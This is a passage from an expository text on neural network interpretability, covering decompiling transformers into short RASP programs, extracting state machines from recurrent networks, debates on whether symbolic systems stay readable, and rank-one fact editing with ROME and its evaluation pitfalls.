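They repeat this with different values of λ and keep the shortest program that matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. A match requires the same prediction at every position where the network was trained to answer, so one wrong number in a sorted list of 40 makes the whole list a mismatch.

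The remaining program is short, but its operations are still tables of numbers. The last step tries to replace each table with a named operation from a small library, such as "select the positions whose token equals this one". If no named operation fits, the method pushes the table's entries towards zero and whole numbers to make the table easier to read.

One task was to find the most frequent letter in a string. Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer network and a four-layer network to do it, whose exact translations have 56 and 16,201,616 lines. Both shrank to the same three lines, given here in simplified notation:

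```
share  = aggregate(everything so far, token)
scores = project(share, each letter to itself)
output = softmax(scores)
```

For "banana", with one marker before the word and one after it, the first line gives 3/8 for "a", 2/8 for "n" and 1/8 for "b". The second line turns these shares into scores and ignores the markers, so "a" scores highest. Anyone can check that this method is correct. The program also matched the one-layer network on 99% of inputs.

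Another network learned to copy a list in which no number appears twice. Its program is almost as short:

```
before = the token one position earlier
match  = positions where before equals the current token
next   = the token at those positions
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 23. The program looks for a position right after a 23, finds the 6, and writes it. It finds the first number and the end of the list by treating the markers specially.

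A reader of this program can predict where it would go wrong. In the list 14, 23, 6, 23, 9, two positions come right after a 23, so the program would give 6 and 9 equal weight. Such lists were outside the network's task, but the example shows that reading a program can reveal failures that a test score doesn't. The program also covers lists of every length, whereas a circuit usually describes the network's connections for one kind of prompt.

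A third example makes an interesting contrast with Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit, which compared an average with a fixed threshold and so failed on long lists. One of Huang and colleagues' networks had to say which symbols could come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. It also uses averages, but compares them with the share of the start marker, which appears exactly once. After two opening brackets and one closing one, the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4, so the depth is

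(2/4 - 1/4) / (1/4) = 1

In a longer string, all three shares shrink together, and the answer stays correct. The network allows another opening bracket if the depth is below 4, a closing bracket if it is above 0, and the end of the string if it is 0.

### Which networks have short programs?

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. For each of eight algorithmic tasks, including sorting, counting and several kinds of copying, at least one network still worked on the longer inputs, and the method decompiled a network. The method failed on three other tasks, for which no network worked on the longer inputs: adding binary numbers, copying strings with repeats, and deciding whether a string has an even number of ones.

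They also tested the method on networks trained on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by precise rules. The method decompiled nine of the 14 networks that generalised to longer strings, and none of the three that didn't.

This fits an earlier conjecture that a transformer trained on short inputs will handle longer ones if a short RASP program solves the task at every length. A network should keep working on longer inputs if it has learned such a program, but not if it relies on a mix of rules for short inputs. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the failures to decompile as a finding about the networks, not a flaw in the method.

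The method failed to decompile five networks that generalised. One of them handled brackets nested up to three deep and got every test right. The method succeeded on the networks for depths of two, four and twelve. Huang and colleagues found that layer normalisation mattered in all five failures, so constants could not replace it. A short program might still exist in a language that includes division by the standard deviation.

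The method can also decompile networks that do not generalise to the longest inputs. It decompiled at least three of these when the researchers retrained networks for the eight tasks from ten random starting points each.

Part of the link could come from the test itself. The method had to match each network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including those where a network that didn't generalise produced nonsense, which is hard to reproduce with a short program. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond 100. When the program had to match only the short inputs, the method worked for three of the six. For the other three, replacing layer normalisation with constants still eliminated almost all agreement with the original network. So this method can fail to find a short program even in a network that is right on nearly every input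 it was trained for.

The random starting point of training also affects how a network works. All ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter decompiled to the same program, although pruning had left seven different patterns of connections. Of the ten trained to count from one number to another, only one generalised, and only that one could be decompiled.

Even a single network can change its method during training. One network learned to copy strings in which single symbols could repeat but pairs couldn't. After 3,300 training steps, its program compared the last two symbols separately and added the scores. Later, its program first combined three neighbouring symbols into a single variable, which has 4,096 possible values when there are 16 symbols. The network performed equally well at both points, so an engineer who had decompiled the earlier version would have had the wrong program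 for the later one and couldn't have detected this from the test scores.

### What a 90% match leaves out

Huang and colleagues chose the 90% threshold by common sense. It is reasonable for showing that a network roughly follows an algorithm, but meeting it is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a network sorts 99% of lists correctly, and the extracted program sorts all of them correctly. The program matches the network on 99% of lists, far above the threshold, but it predicts none of the network's mistakes, which are often what an engineer wants to find.

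For the same reason, a proof about the program may not hold for the network. Even if the program provably never outputs a number that wasn't in the list, the network might still do so on an input where the two differ. To extend the proof to the network, someone would also have to prove that the two always agree, or at least agree on that property. The match is also an average over random inputs like those used in training, and someone trying to break the network would choose different ones.

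The programs are less readable than the best examples suggest. Across all the published programs, the method replaced only 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of feed-forward operations with named ones. The rest are tables of numbers or small networks, which people have to interpret from charts. In the sorting program, one feed-forward operation had no match in the library. Huang and colleagues examined its outputs and concluded that it picks the largest entry in a list, or signals the end when no entry stands out. This is plausible, but it is people's interpretation of the operation, like the labels they give to features.

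Replacing tables with named operations sometimes reduces the match. The average match stayed at about 95%, but it fell from 94% to 86% for one counting program and from 92% to 80% for a program that finds the majority in three interleaved strings. In these two cases, the most readable version no longer meets the 90% standard.

### Recurrent networks as machines with states

Deciding whether a string has an even number of ones defeated the transformers, but it is easy for a recurrent network, which takes one symbol at a time and carries its activations forward. The exclusive-or network does the job if one of its inputs is its own previous output:

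```
s     = state + bit
state = ReLU(s) - 2*ReLU(s - 1)
```

Starting from 0, the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 give the states 1, 1, 0, 1. The last state is 1 because the number of ones is odd. This network is a finite-state machine, a device with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Its whole behaviour fits in a table with two states and two inputs.

A trained network's state is normally a long list of numbers, but these lists may fall into tight groups. If they do, researchers can treat each group as one state and record in a table which group follows which. They have extracted finite-state machines from small recurrent networks this way since the 1990s. The table predicts the network well as long as the groups stay separate, but on long inputs small errors can build up until the state drifts from one group into another.

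The table can also become too large to read. For one kind of bracket nested up to 12 deep, 13 states are enough, one for each depth from 0 to 12. With two kinds, the machine needs a separate state for each possible sequence of open brackets, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 4,096 = 8,191 states.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, added a step that turns the table into code. Their method, MIPS, trains a recurrent network on a task and uses an autoencoder to convert its state into whole numbers, which gives a finite-state machine. It then searches for a formula that reproduces the table and writes it in Python. For the example above, the formula would be `state = state != bit`. For a task that tracks one kind of bracket, the formula might add 1 to the state at each opening bracket and subtract 1 at each closing one, however many states the table has.

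MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, a 2023 language model trained on a great deal of human code, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not, which leaves 19 that neither solved. Today's language models write code much better than GPT-4 did, so the comparison matters mainly as evidence that an algorithm can be extracted from a network without any human examples of code. The comparison doesn't measure how faithfully a program reproduces the network it came from, since a program can solve a task perfectly without copying the network's errors.

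### Fitting a new program to the outputs

An engineer can also ignore the weights, run the network on many inputs, and fit a new program to the outputs. For Aytekin's x² network, this program might be `return x*x`. Between -2.5 and 2.5, it stays within about 0.4 of the network's output, but outside that range the two diverge. The exact five-line tree, which comes from the weights, matches the network there too.

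`x*x` is the better program for computing squares and makes the network unnecessary, but the tree is better for predicting what the network will do.

Researchers use the first approach for controllers such as game-playing networks and call it policy distillation. They record what the network does in many situations and fit a decision tree to these examples. In the simplest version, the tree's small mistakes lead to situations that the network never reached. The examples don't cover these situations, so the tree makes larger mistakes there. VIPER, a method from 2018, deals with this by letting the tree play, recording what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches, and refitting the tree to the old and new examples together. It also gives more weight to situations in which a wrong move would do more harm.

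Engineers can run the resulting tree in place of the network and prove things about it. This requires tests that people understand, such as whether the ball is above the paddle. A tree that tests single pixels would be hard to follow even if it were small. The tree does not explain the network, though, because it is fitted using only the network's outputs and the network's estimates of how good each move is.

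Matching a network's outputs can't show which algorithm the network uses. Sun and Toneva built sorting and counting networks from RASP programs, and all of them reached at least 96% accuracy on the same task. A program fitted to the outputs of a counting network could therefore easily be one that sorts.

Huang and colleagues' method is mostly extraction, since each `select` line comes from a particular head and its original table comes from the weights. But the constants behind closed gates and the replacements for feed-forward layers are fitted, meaning they are trained to preserve the outputs. Replacing a table with a named operation is also judged by whether the final predictions stay the same. The more of a program comes from steps like these, the more evidence is needed to show that it describes the network's own algorithm. Such evidence could come from changing an activation in the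 network and checking that the program predicts the effect.

### Training networks that are easy to convert

A researcher who expects to need a program can train a network in a form that converts into one. Friedman and colleagues did this in 2023 with Transformer Programs. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes these as transformers with discrete values, trained under constraints that allow people to decompile them into readable programs.

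In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to the existing activations, which mixes the variables together. A Transformer Program keeps each attention head's output separate, much as Tracr gives each variable its own space. It also restricts values to a fixed set, so a table can describe each operation completely. The conversion therefore doesn't need a 90% threshold or pruning that might lose part of the behaviour.

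The restriction can make a network worse at its task, and networks already trained without it can't be converted this way. An exact program may also have too many lines or tables to follow. In 2025, Lai-Dang and colleagues tried to narrow the performance gap between restricted and ordinary networks, and in 2026, Zhang and colleagues extracted algorithms from a "discrete transformer". Gao and colleagues' sparse models involve a similar trade-off.

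### Could a language model have a short program?

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program. Each of their networks learned one task with one rule. A language model's training data includes grammar, facts about the world and many kinds of problem, and they see no reason to expect a short program to cover all of this.

They are more hopeful about parts of a language model. In the copying program, the network looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. Researchers have found attention heads that do this in real language models, and call them induction heads. A language model might therefore contain short programs for particular jobs, such as copying a name or tracking brackets, even if no short program describes the whole model.

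Nobody has yet used this method to extract such a program from a language model. The method currently requires GPT-2's way of marking positions, which most newer models don't use. Layer normalisation may be less of an obstacle, since Baroni and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning can replace it with a linear step in GPT-2 models with little loss of performance. Deciding what the program should match is a harder problem. For sorting, Huang and colleagues could generate random lists and compare every answer. To extract a program for one job inside a language model, they would first have to specify which texts involve that job and which part of the model's output depends on it.

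## Would a symbolic program for the same task stay readable?

A symbolic program that could do everything a language model does would be enormous. Nobody has built one, so people disagree about whether anyone could read it. Some think networks are hard to understand because of their form, since training adjusts millions of unnamed numbers at once. Others think the difficulty comes from the task, and expect any system that could do it to be about as hard to understand.

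### Taking the names away

John Wentworth, who does research on AI alignment, argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that people overrate the readability of symbolic models. His example is a causal model, a diagram of what influences what:

```
season -> sprinkler -> wet pavement -> slippery pavement
season -> rain      -> wet pavement
```

The season affects both the rain and the use of the sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram seems to explain itself. But a computer that calculates with it uses only the arrows and the probabilities attached to them. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe how the season affects someone's room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. Without the names, both models look like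 this:

```
G1 -> G2 -> G4 -> G5
G1 -> G3 -> G4
```

Nothing here shows whether G4 stands for a wet pavement or a good night's sleep. In Wentworth's view, interpreting a model means connecting its parts to things in the world, so a fair test of a symbolic program's readability would remove the names and ask people to recover them. Researchers already have to work out what the units of a network stand for.

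Names can also be wrong. Suppose a program sets `rain` to true whenever a sensor measures humidity above 90%. On a foggy morning, `rain` will be true even if it isn't raining, and nobody could discover the error from the diagram. Wentworth thinks it may be lucky that neural networks have overtaken other methods, because their units have no names that could mislead people into thinking they understand them.

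The AI researcher Drew McDermott gave a similar warning in 1976. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his advice that programmers who call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether they can still convince anyone that it does some part of understanding. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Ireson-Paine's summary of McDermott's paper of the same name, explains that these names describe what programmers would like a program to do, not what it does.

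In *Truly Part of You*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied the test to stored facts. A program might contain `IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)`. With random names, this becomes `G1071(G1072, G1073)`, which could just as well be about hamburgers. Yudkowsky argues that once someone deletes the English names, the program can't regenerate them.

Names matter less in an ordinary program. Here is part of some payroll software with its names removed:

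```
G1 = G2 * G3
if G2 > 40:
    G1 = G1 + (G2 - 40) * G3 * 0.5
```

Many readers will guess that G2 is the hours worked in a week, G3 is the hourly wage and G1 is the pay, with overtime paid at one and a half times the usual rate. They can guess this without the original names because `*`, `>` and `if` keep their defined meanings, and the numbers 40 and 0.5 are good clues. In `IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)`, nearly all the meaning was in the names. Wentworth's argument is therefore stronger against diagrams and lists of facts than against programs that calculate something recognisable. The operations in a network also have public definitions, but a weighted sum of 4,000 unnamed inputs offers few clues to what it represents.

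### What the critics of the argument replied

One commenter on Wentworth's post thought he had answered the wrong claim. People can make a neural network readable by choosing a meaning for each unit in advance and setting the weights to match, as with the exclusive-or network, but deep learning doesn't work this way. Causal diagrams are usually easier to read because a person designed them, and any system that learns its own parts lacks this advantage.

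This also explains why the names in ordinary programs are usually accurate. A programmer chooses a name and writes code to match it, and colleagues who use the variable will probably notice if it holds something else. A name is evidence of what the programmer intended, even though, as Wentworth points out, a computer would calculate the same results with any names.

Another commenter objected that the post's title ignored size. A model with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000 for the same job. If the models have a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, the smaller one may still be easier to interpret in some technical sense, but no one will understand either. The commenter suggested the more modest claim that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too.

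A third objection was that knowing the procedure that uses the parts is valuable in itself. If researchers discovered that a network was carrying out a known method of probabilistic reasoning on a huge causal model, they would regard this as great progress, even if they couldn't name a single variable in the model. An engineer who builds the causal model directly has this knowledge from the start, and could say, for example, that new evidence can affect a conclusion only along the model's arrows.

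A commenter who works on probabilistic programming, in which programs describe uncertain processes, gave examples of large symbolic models that people can work with, including the Unity game engine, Pixar's software for simulating light, and an epidemic simulator. No one person understands the whole of any of these, but they are all useful and far more readable than a trained network. The commenter added that people know how to design and build such models, though programs that could write them automatically are still at an early stage. The person who had raised the issue of size was instead worried that neither learned programs nor neural networks would be readable by the time AI reached human-level general ability. A program that learned a model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated than today's small learned programs. It would have to invent its own parts, and no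 one knows how to automatically give accurate English names to, say, a great physicist's rules of thumb.

### Is the task to blame?

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, argues that the task itself makes these systems hard to interpret. The argument uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as someone choosing between 10 equally likely tokens. To reach a low perplexity on everything people have written, a system has to use knowledge of grammar, law, chemistry, the plots of novels and much else. 1a3orn predicts that any system that matched GPT-4's perplexity would at first be very hard to interpret, because its internal representations would have to cover all of this.

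No symbolic system has come close to that perplexity, so nobody can test the prediction directly. Such a system would plausibly have to be huge. But a huge system can still be orderly, and there is evidence that a system's form also affects how readable it is. Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers predicted code as well as ordinary ones did, but with much smaller circuits. The task can't account for the difference, because it was the same for both. A commenter on 1a3orn's post also objected that real networks are full of superposition and confused representations, and 1a3orn agreed that the post had made interpretation sound too easy.

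1a3orn also thinks that intelligence probably requires a massive number of simple, uniform units, as in brains and neural networks. One critic pointed out that a computer chip already has such units, its transistors, and can still run readable software. Even if intelligence needs these units in its hardware, it may not also need a neural network in its software.

The same critic agreed that complexity comes largely from the task, but thought 1a3orn's argument significantly contradicted itself. To interpret a network fully, researchers would have to recover the procedure it carries out and describe it at a higher level, which would more or less produce a symbolic program. If such a program exists, it makes sense to want to write it directly instead of training a network and translating it.

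1a3orn answered that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it. For instance, every ReLU network has an exactly equivalent decision tree, but a method that searched only among trees might not find it in any practical amount of time. The critic replied that training finds its procedures blindly, so people who understood a task should need fewer steps. Another participant gave the example of chess, where programmers once wrote rules by hand for judging positions. These rules worked well until neural networks replaced them.

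People wrote readable chess rules that played well, which shows that the aim of a readable program is coherent, but those rules lost to networks even though people had studied the game for centuries. The critic also assumes that a fully interpreted network would be short enough to read. So far, decompilation has produced short programs only for networks trained on single tasks.

### Readable facts or readable learning

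Yudkowsky is the best-known critic of "giant inscrutable matrices", his term for the weights of modern networks, and in 2025 several people tried to work out what he would have preferred. A commenter on Cole Wyeth's essay from that year, *Glass box learners want to be black box*, asked whether a readable AI's source code would contain facts such as "tires are usually black". Code that contained such facts would be extremely complicated, because the world is complicated. Otherwise, the code would have to define an algorithm for learning them. That algorithm might be short and clear, but GPT-3's learning algorithm was too, and Yudkowsky considers GPT-3 inscrutable.

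There is a position between these two. A learning algorithm could store what it learns in a format that people understand, even if there were far too many facts to read. An entry might look like this:

```
claim:      things of type C771 usually have property C90
confidence: 0.93
learned at: observation 1,204,551
used in:    plans 88 and 412
```

Even if nobody knows that C771 means "tire" and C90 means "black", an engineer could look up the observation the claim came from, lower its confidence, or delete it and check whether plans 88 and 412 change. In a network, by contrast, no one has specified where a fact begins and ends. Some participants in the 2025 discussion would accept an unreadable model of the world if people could read the part of the system that holds its goals. Such a design is still hypothetical, because nobody has shown how a system could learn symbolic entries like these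 from text and perform as well as a language model.

Wyeth doubts that starting with a readable program would help much. He thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but expects it to learn and modify itself until it looks like noise. He calls his essay "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification".

One piece of the mathematics is a theorem by Shane Legg. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Given any program `predict` that guesses the next bit of a sequence, one can write:

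```
def next_bit(history):
    return 1 - predict(history)
```

This program generates a sequence that `predict` gets wrong at every step. For example, if `predict` starts by guessing 0 and then always repeats the last bit, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The program is barely longer than `predict`, so every predictor fails to learn some sequence that is only slightly more complex than the predictor itself. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must therefore be about that complex itself. Wyeth connects this to language models, where the training algorithm is simple but the trained model, which learns from its context, is complex.

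Another of his reasons is that a perfectly compressed object looks random, because any pattern left in it would allow further compression. To the extent that learning is compression, a system should look more like noise as it learns more.

Legg's theorem sets a minimum length for certain predictors, but a long program can still be well structured. The point about compression applies fully only to systems with no redundancy, and trained networks have plenty, since engineers can often store the weights in a quarter of the original bits with little loss of performance. Programmers also add redundancy on purpose to make code readable. The name `overtime_rate` is longer than `r`, and a comment doesn't change what the program does. A system under pressure to be small would remove both, so Wyeth's argument gives a reason to expect learned programs to become unreadable unless training rewards readability.

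Wyeth concludes that a short starting algorithm may add nothing to safety once the system has turned into noise. He thinks it matters more whether the system is optimising something that is safe to optimise, and that a simple algorithm doesn't necessarily make this easier to find out. One commenter partly disagreed, arguing that understanding a system's design can at least rule out particular kinds of failure.

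### Rules by the thousand

These arguments can be compared with the history of large symbolic systems built for tasks that call for judgement. XCON, an expert system (a program made of rules taken from human experts), worked out which parts a customer of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) needed for a VAX computer and how they should fit together. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of university lecture notes, DEC had first tried to write a conventional program for this and failed. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

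Each XCON rule states a condition and an action. In a much simplified form, two such rules might be:

```
if an item has no slot and a cabinet has a free slot:
    put the item in that slot
if an item has no slot:
    add a cabinet to the order
```

Each rule makes sense by itself, but both apply when an item has no slot and a cabinet has room. If the software then picks the lower one, the customer pays for an unnecessary cabinet. Rule-based systems have ways of choosing, such as preferring the more specific rule, but then a new rule can affect when the old ones run. With 6,200 rules, about 19 million pairs could interact, though most never will.

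*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules in seven years. About half of the rules changed every year, or roughly 12 each working day. The system still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change. The lecture notes describe the rewriting it needed as expensive.

So even a program written entirely in named rules can become hard to control. This happened to XCON partly because DEC kept changing its products, which would have required new rules in any language. But DEC also thought the form of the rules mattered, and it developed a new rule language, RIME, to make XCON's successor easier to maintain. XCON's engineers could still read any rule they suspected of causing a problem, which engineers can't do with a neural network's weights.

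Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is a much larger project. Its staff set out to write down common sense by hand, including facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, in a logical language that a computer can reason with. According to a column on the website Cognitive World that favours this approach, Cyc has 15 million rules and assertions and can answer trillions of trillions of trillions of questions by combining them in a few steps of reasoning. The number of questions does not measure how many of the answers are right.

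Reading all 15 million entries in Cyc at ten seconds each would take about 20 years of full-time work. Checking one answer doesn't require reading them all, because a chain of a few reasoning steps uses only a few entries, each written in named terms. Predicting which questions Cyc will fail to answer is harder, because that depends on what is missing from the whole collection.

Cyc's size hasn't given it the abilities of a language model. Brachman and Levesque wrote in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) that arguably no AI system with serious general common sense had ever emerged. They think common sense can't be built by collecting fragments of knowledge, however many there are. Mitchell gives a related reason for the failures of expert systems in the 1980s. The experts who supplied the rules relied on common sense without realizing it, so it never got into the program.

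Cyc and XCON show that people can keep individual rules readable in very large collections. But neither system did what a language model does, so no one knows how readable a symbolic system for the same task would be.

### Do simple models help the people who use them?

For smaller tasks, researchers can compare readable models with networks directly. The usual candidates are linear models, lists of rules and decision trees. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, denies that any of these is readable by nature. He separates several things that people mean when they call a model transparent:

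- **Simulatability.** A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability.** Every input, parameter and step has a meaning that people can put into words.
- **Algorithmic transparency.** People understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it always arrives at the same solution.

Linear models do well on algorithmic transparency, but one with 10,000 inputs isn't simulatable, and neither is a very deep decision tree. Lipton thinks a compact neural network could be more transparent than either. He adds that linear models often match networks only when engineers give them complicated, hand-built inputs, which make the models less decomposable.

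Even a single weight with a clear name can be misleading. Lipton mentions that the weight linking vaccination to flu can be positive or negative depending on the model's other inputs. The invented figures below show how the sign can change.

| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 800 people, 10% get flu | 200 people, 20% get flu |
| Younger people | 200 people, 2% get flu | 800 people, 4% get flu |
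| Everyone | 1,000 people, 8.4% get flu | 1,000 people, 7.2% get flu |

The vaccine halves the risk in both age groups. But older people are more likely to catch flu and more likely to have the vaccine, so a model that leaves out age will give vaccination a positive weight. A reader who treats this weight as the vaccine's effect will conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the opposite case in 2019. She argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of training an opaque one and explaining it afterwards. An explanation that is simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs, and nobody can be sure which. If it were right for all of them, people could use it in place of the model. One of her examples predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

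```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male:         predict arrest
elif age is 21-23 and priors are 2 or 3: predict arrest
elif priors are more than 3:             predict arrest
else:                                    predict no arrest
```

These rules, which an algorithm learned from data, were about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that some American courts use. Anyone can see that the rules treat young men differently from young women, and can object. Rudin thinks such models exist for many problems. When many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance one is simple.

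Lipton and Rudin disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Rudin's four-line list is readable by Lipton's standards, because a person can work through it in seconds and every term has a meaning. Her argument is strongest where the inputs already mean something, such as age or previous offences. She doesn't claim that four lines could predict the next word of any text, so her examples are compatible with 1a3orn's view of language models. But when someone trains a large network on a small table of meaningful numbers, her examples are evidence against the claim that the task required an unreadable model.

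Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether simple models help people in practice. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see the model's calculation, and others saw only the result. Those who saw the two-fact calculation were best at predicting the model's estimate for a new apartment.

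However, participants who could see the calculation didn't make better use of the model's advice. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, they were less likely to correct it, apparently because the extra information distracted them. Readability made the model easier to predict but didn't help people notice its errors. The models were tiny compared with XCON. The participants also weren't experts, and professionals who review a model carefully might do better.

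### Code that nobody has time to read

Readable code is less useful if nobody reads it. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner ported 535,496 lines of Bun, his software for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days. That pace, nearly 49,000 lines a day, is possible only with machine-written code. At five seconds a line, one person would need more than 90 eight-hour days to read the code once.

A port is easier to check than a new program, because engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. They can therefore trust much of the code without reading it, as they would trust a network after testing it, with the same limits on what passing tests can show.

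Function names can also mislead in a program written by a language model. The model gives its functions sensible names because it learned from code that had them. If it calls a function `is_safe_path` and the function returns True for some unsafe paths, a reader in a hurry will trust the name. In older software, a colleague who had used the function for years might have noticed the error, but in a program of half a million lines that is two weeks old, perhaps nobody has looked at the function.

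But a reader who does look has only that function to check. If a server running such code exposes a private file, an engineer can trace the request to `is_safe_path`, read its ten lines, and find the case it misses, even if no one has read them before.

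## Can a network be corrected the way a program is patched?

An engineer who finds that `is_safe_path` misses a case can usually fix it with a patch that changes a line or two. A good patch corrects the faulty case without changing the program's other behavior, and is short enough for a colleague to review before anyone runs it.

The exclusive-or network is just as easy to patch. Suppose it should have computed "or", so its output for (1, 1) is wrong. Changing the -2 in its last line, y = h1 - 2*h2, to -1 corrects that output.

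| a | b | h1 | h2 | y before | y after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A reviewer can also work out what the patch does to inputs that aren't bits. It changes the output only when a + b is above 1, because h2 is 0 otherwise. In that range the output used to fall as a + b grew and now stays at 1, so (3, 5) gives 1 instead of -6.

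This patch works because the engineer knows what h2 is for. Suppose she knows only that the output for (1, 1) should be 1. In that case h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, and the last line multiplies them by 1 and -2. The smallest change to these two weights that gives the right answer (measured by the sum of the squared changes) adds 0.4 to one and 0.2 to the other:

1.4 × 2 - 1.8 × 1 = 1

But the network now outputs 1.4 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), which it used to get right. The weight on h1 affects three of the four cases, so changing it to correct one spoils the other two. The engineer can prevent this by requiring those two outputs to stay the same, which leads back to changing -2 to -1. She can do this because there are only four cases to protect. A weight in a language model may affect the replies to millions of prompts, and nobody has a list of them.

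### Rewriting one fact

Researchers have tried to make small, deliberate changes to the weights of language models, mostly to replace one fact with another. The best-known method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats a table of weights W in a feed-forward layer as a memory. The layer's activations for "Eiffel Tower" are a key k, and W turns this key into a value, Wk, which helps the model to answer "Paris". To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME does the following:

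1. Run the model on text about the Eiffel Tower, and record the key k* at the last token of the name.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v* that would make the model answer "Rome" if W produced it. According to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), this step also samples inputs for which the model's outputs should stay the same.
3. Add a table of changes Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k* ≈ v*, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) puts it.

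The simplest suitable table is

Δ = (v* - Wk*)·k*ᵀ / (k*·k*)

This formula gave the 0.4 and 0.2 above. Every row of Δ is a multiple of the same list, k*, so Δ is called "rank-one". For any other key k, the edit changes the output by (v* - Wk*) times (k*·k)/(k*·k*), so it affects every fact whose key has a nonzero dot product with k*. ROME uses a version of Δ that changes the outputs for typical keys less.

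In an invented example, a memory has keys of two numbers, and a positive output means Paris while a negative one means Rome. The edit changes W from (1, -1) to (-1, -1).

| Landmark | Key | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | 1 (Paris) | -1 (Rome) |
| Louvre | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 (Paris) | -1.4 (Rome) |
| Colosseum | (0, 1) | -1 (Rome) | -1 (Rome) |

The edit has also moved the Louvre to Rome. No other choice of W would prevent this, because the Louvre's key is a mixture of the other two keys and must map to Rome if they do. Keys in a real layer have thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room to keep them separate. But a model stores far more facts than that, so some keys have to overlap. AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, limits the damage by allowing only changes that barely affect the outputs for a large sample of known keys.

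### Does editing work in use?

Early tests suggested that editing was nearly perfect. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked this in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, using questions that a model had answered wrongly. They edited in the right answer to one question, asked it again as an ordinary language model test would, and returned to the unedited model before the next question. On a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. A slightly corrected version of ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time, and 41.1% when they reworded the question.

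Much of the gap came from how researchers had scored the answers. Earlier tests used teacher forcing, which gives the model the right answer as part of its input and checks whether it predicts each token from the correct tokens before it. For the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?", the input includes the answer, Horacio Coppola. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the model's own earlier mistakes then have no effect on later tokens. If an answer has three tokens and the model gets each right 90% of the time, independently, teacher forcing gives a score of 90%, but a user would see a fully correct answer only 73% of the time.

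The older tests also cut off each reply at the length of the right answer, so a model that wrote "Horacio Coppola" and then named someone else would get full marks. Yang and colleagues found that this cutoff mainly explained the high scores of two newer methods, GRACE and WISE. On the same Llama 2 model, WISE's score fell from 99.8% under the old scoring to 21.6%, and GRACE's from 98.3% to 1.2%.

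Single edits did little damage to unrelated facts. But software maintainers patch the same program repeatedly for years, and when the researchers made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model, the average success rate fell to about 10%. The models are old and small by current standards, so these figures may not apply to newer ones.

An edited model can also repeat a new fact without drawing the right conclusions from it. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" need separate edits. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues tested edited models on questions that combine an edited fact with another one. For example, if an edit changes who the British prime minister is, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change too. The models usually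 recalled the new fact but did very badly on such questions.

In a program that computes `capital[state["Dallas"]]`, changing the state stored for Dallas to California takes one edit, and the program then returns Sacramento. Claude 3.5 Haiku had two routes to "Austin", one through Texas and one directly from "Dallas". An edit that affected only the route through Texas would leave the direct route still promoting "Austin".

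### Adding a vector

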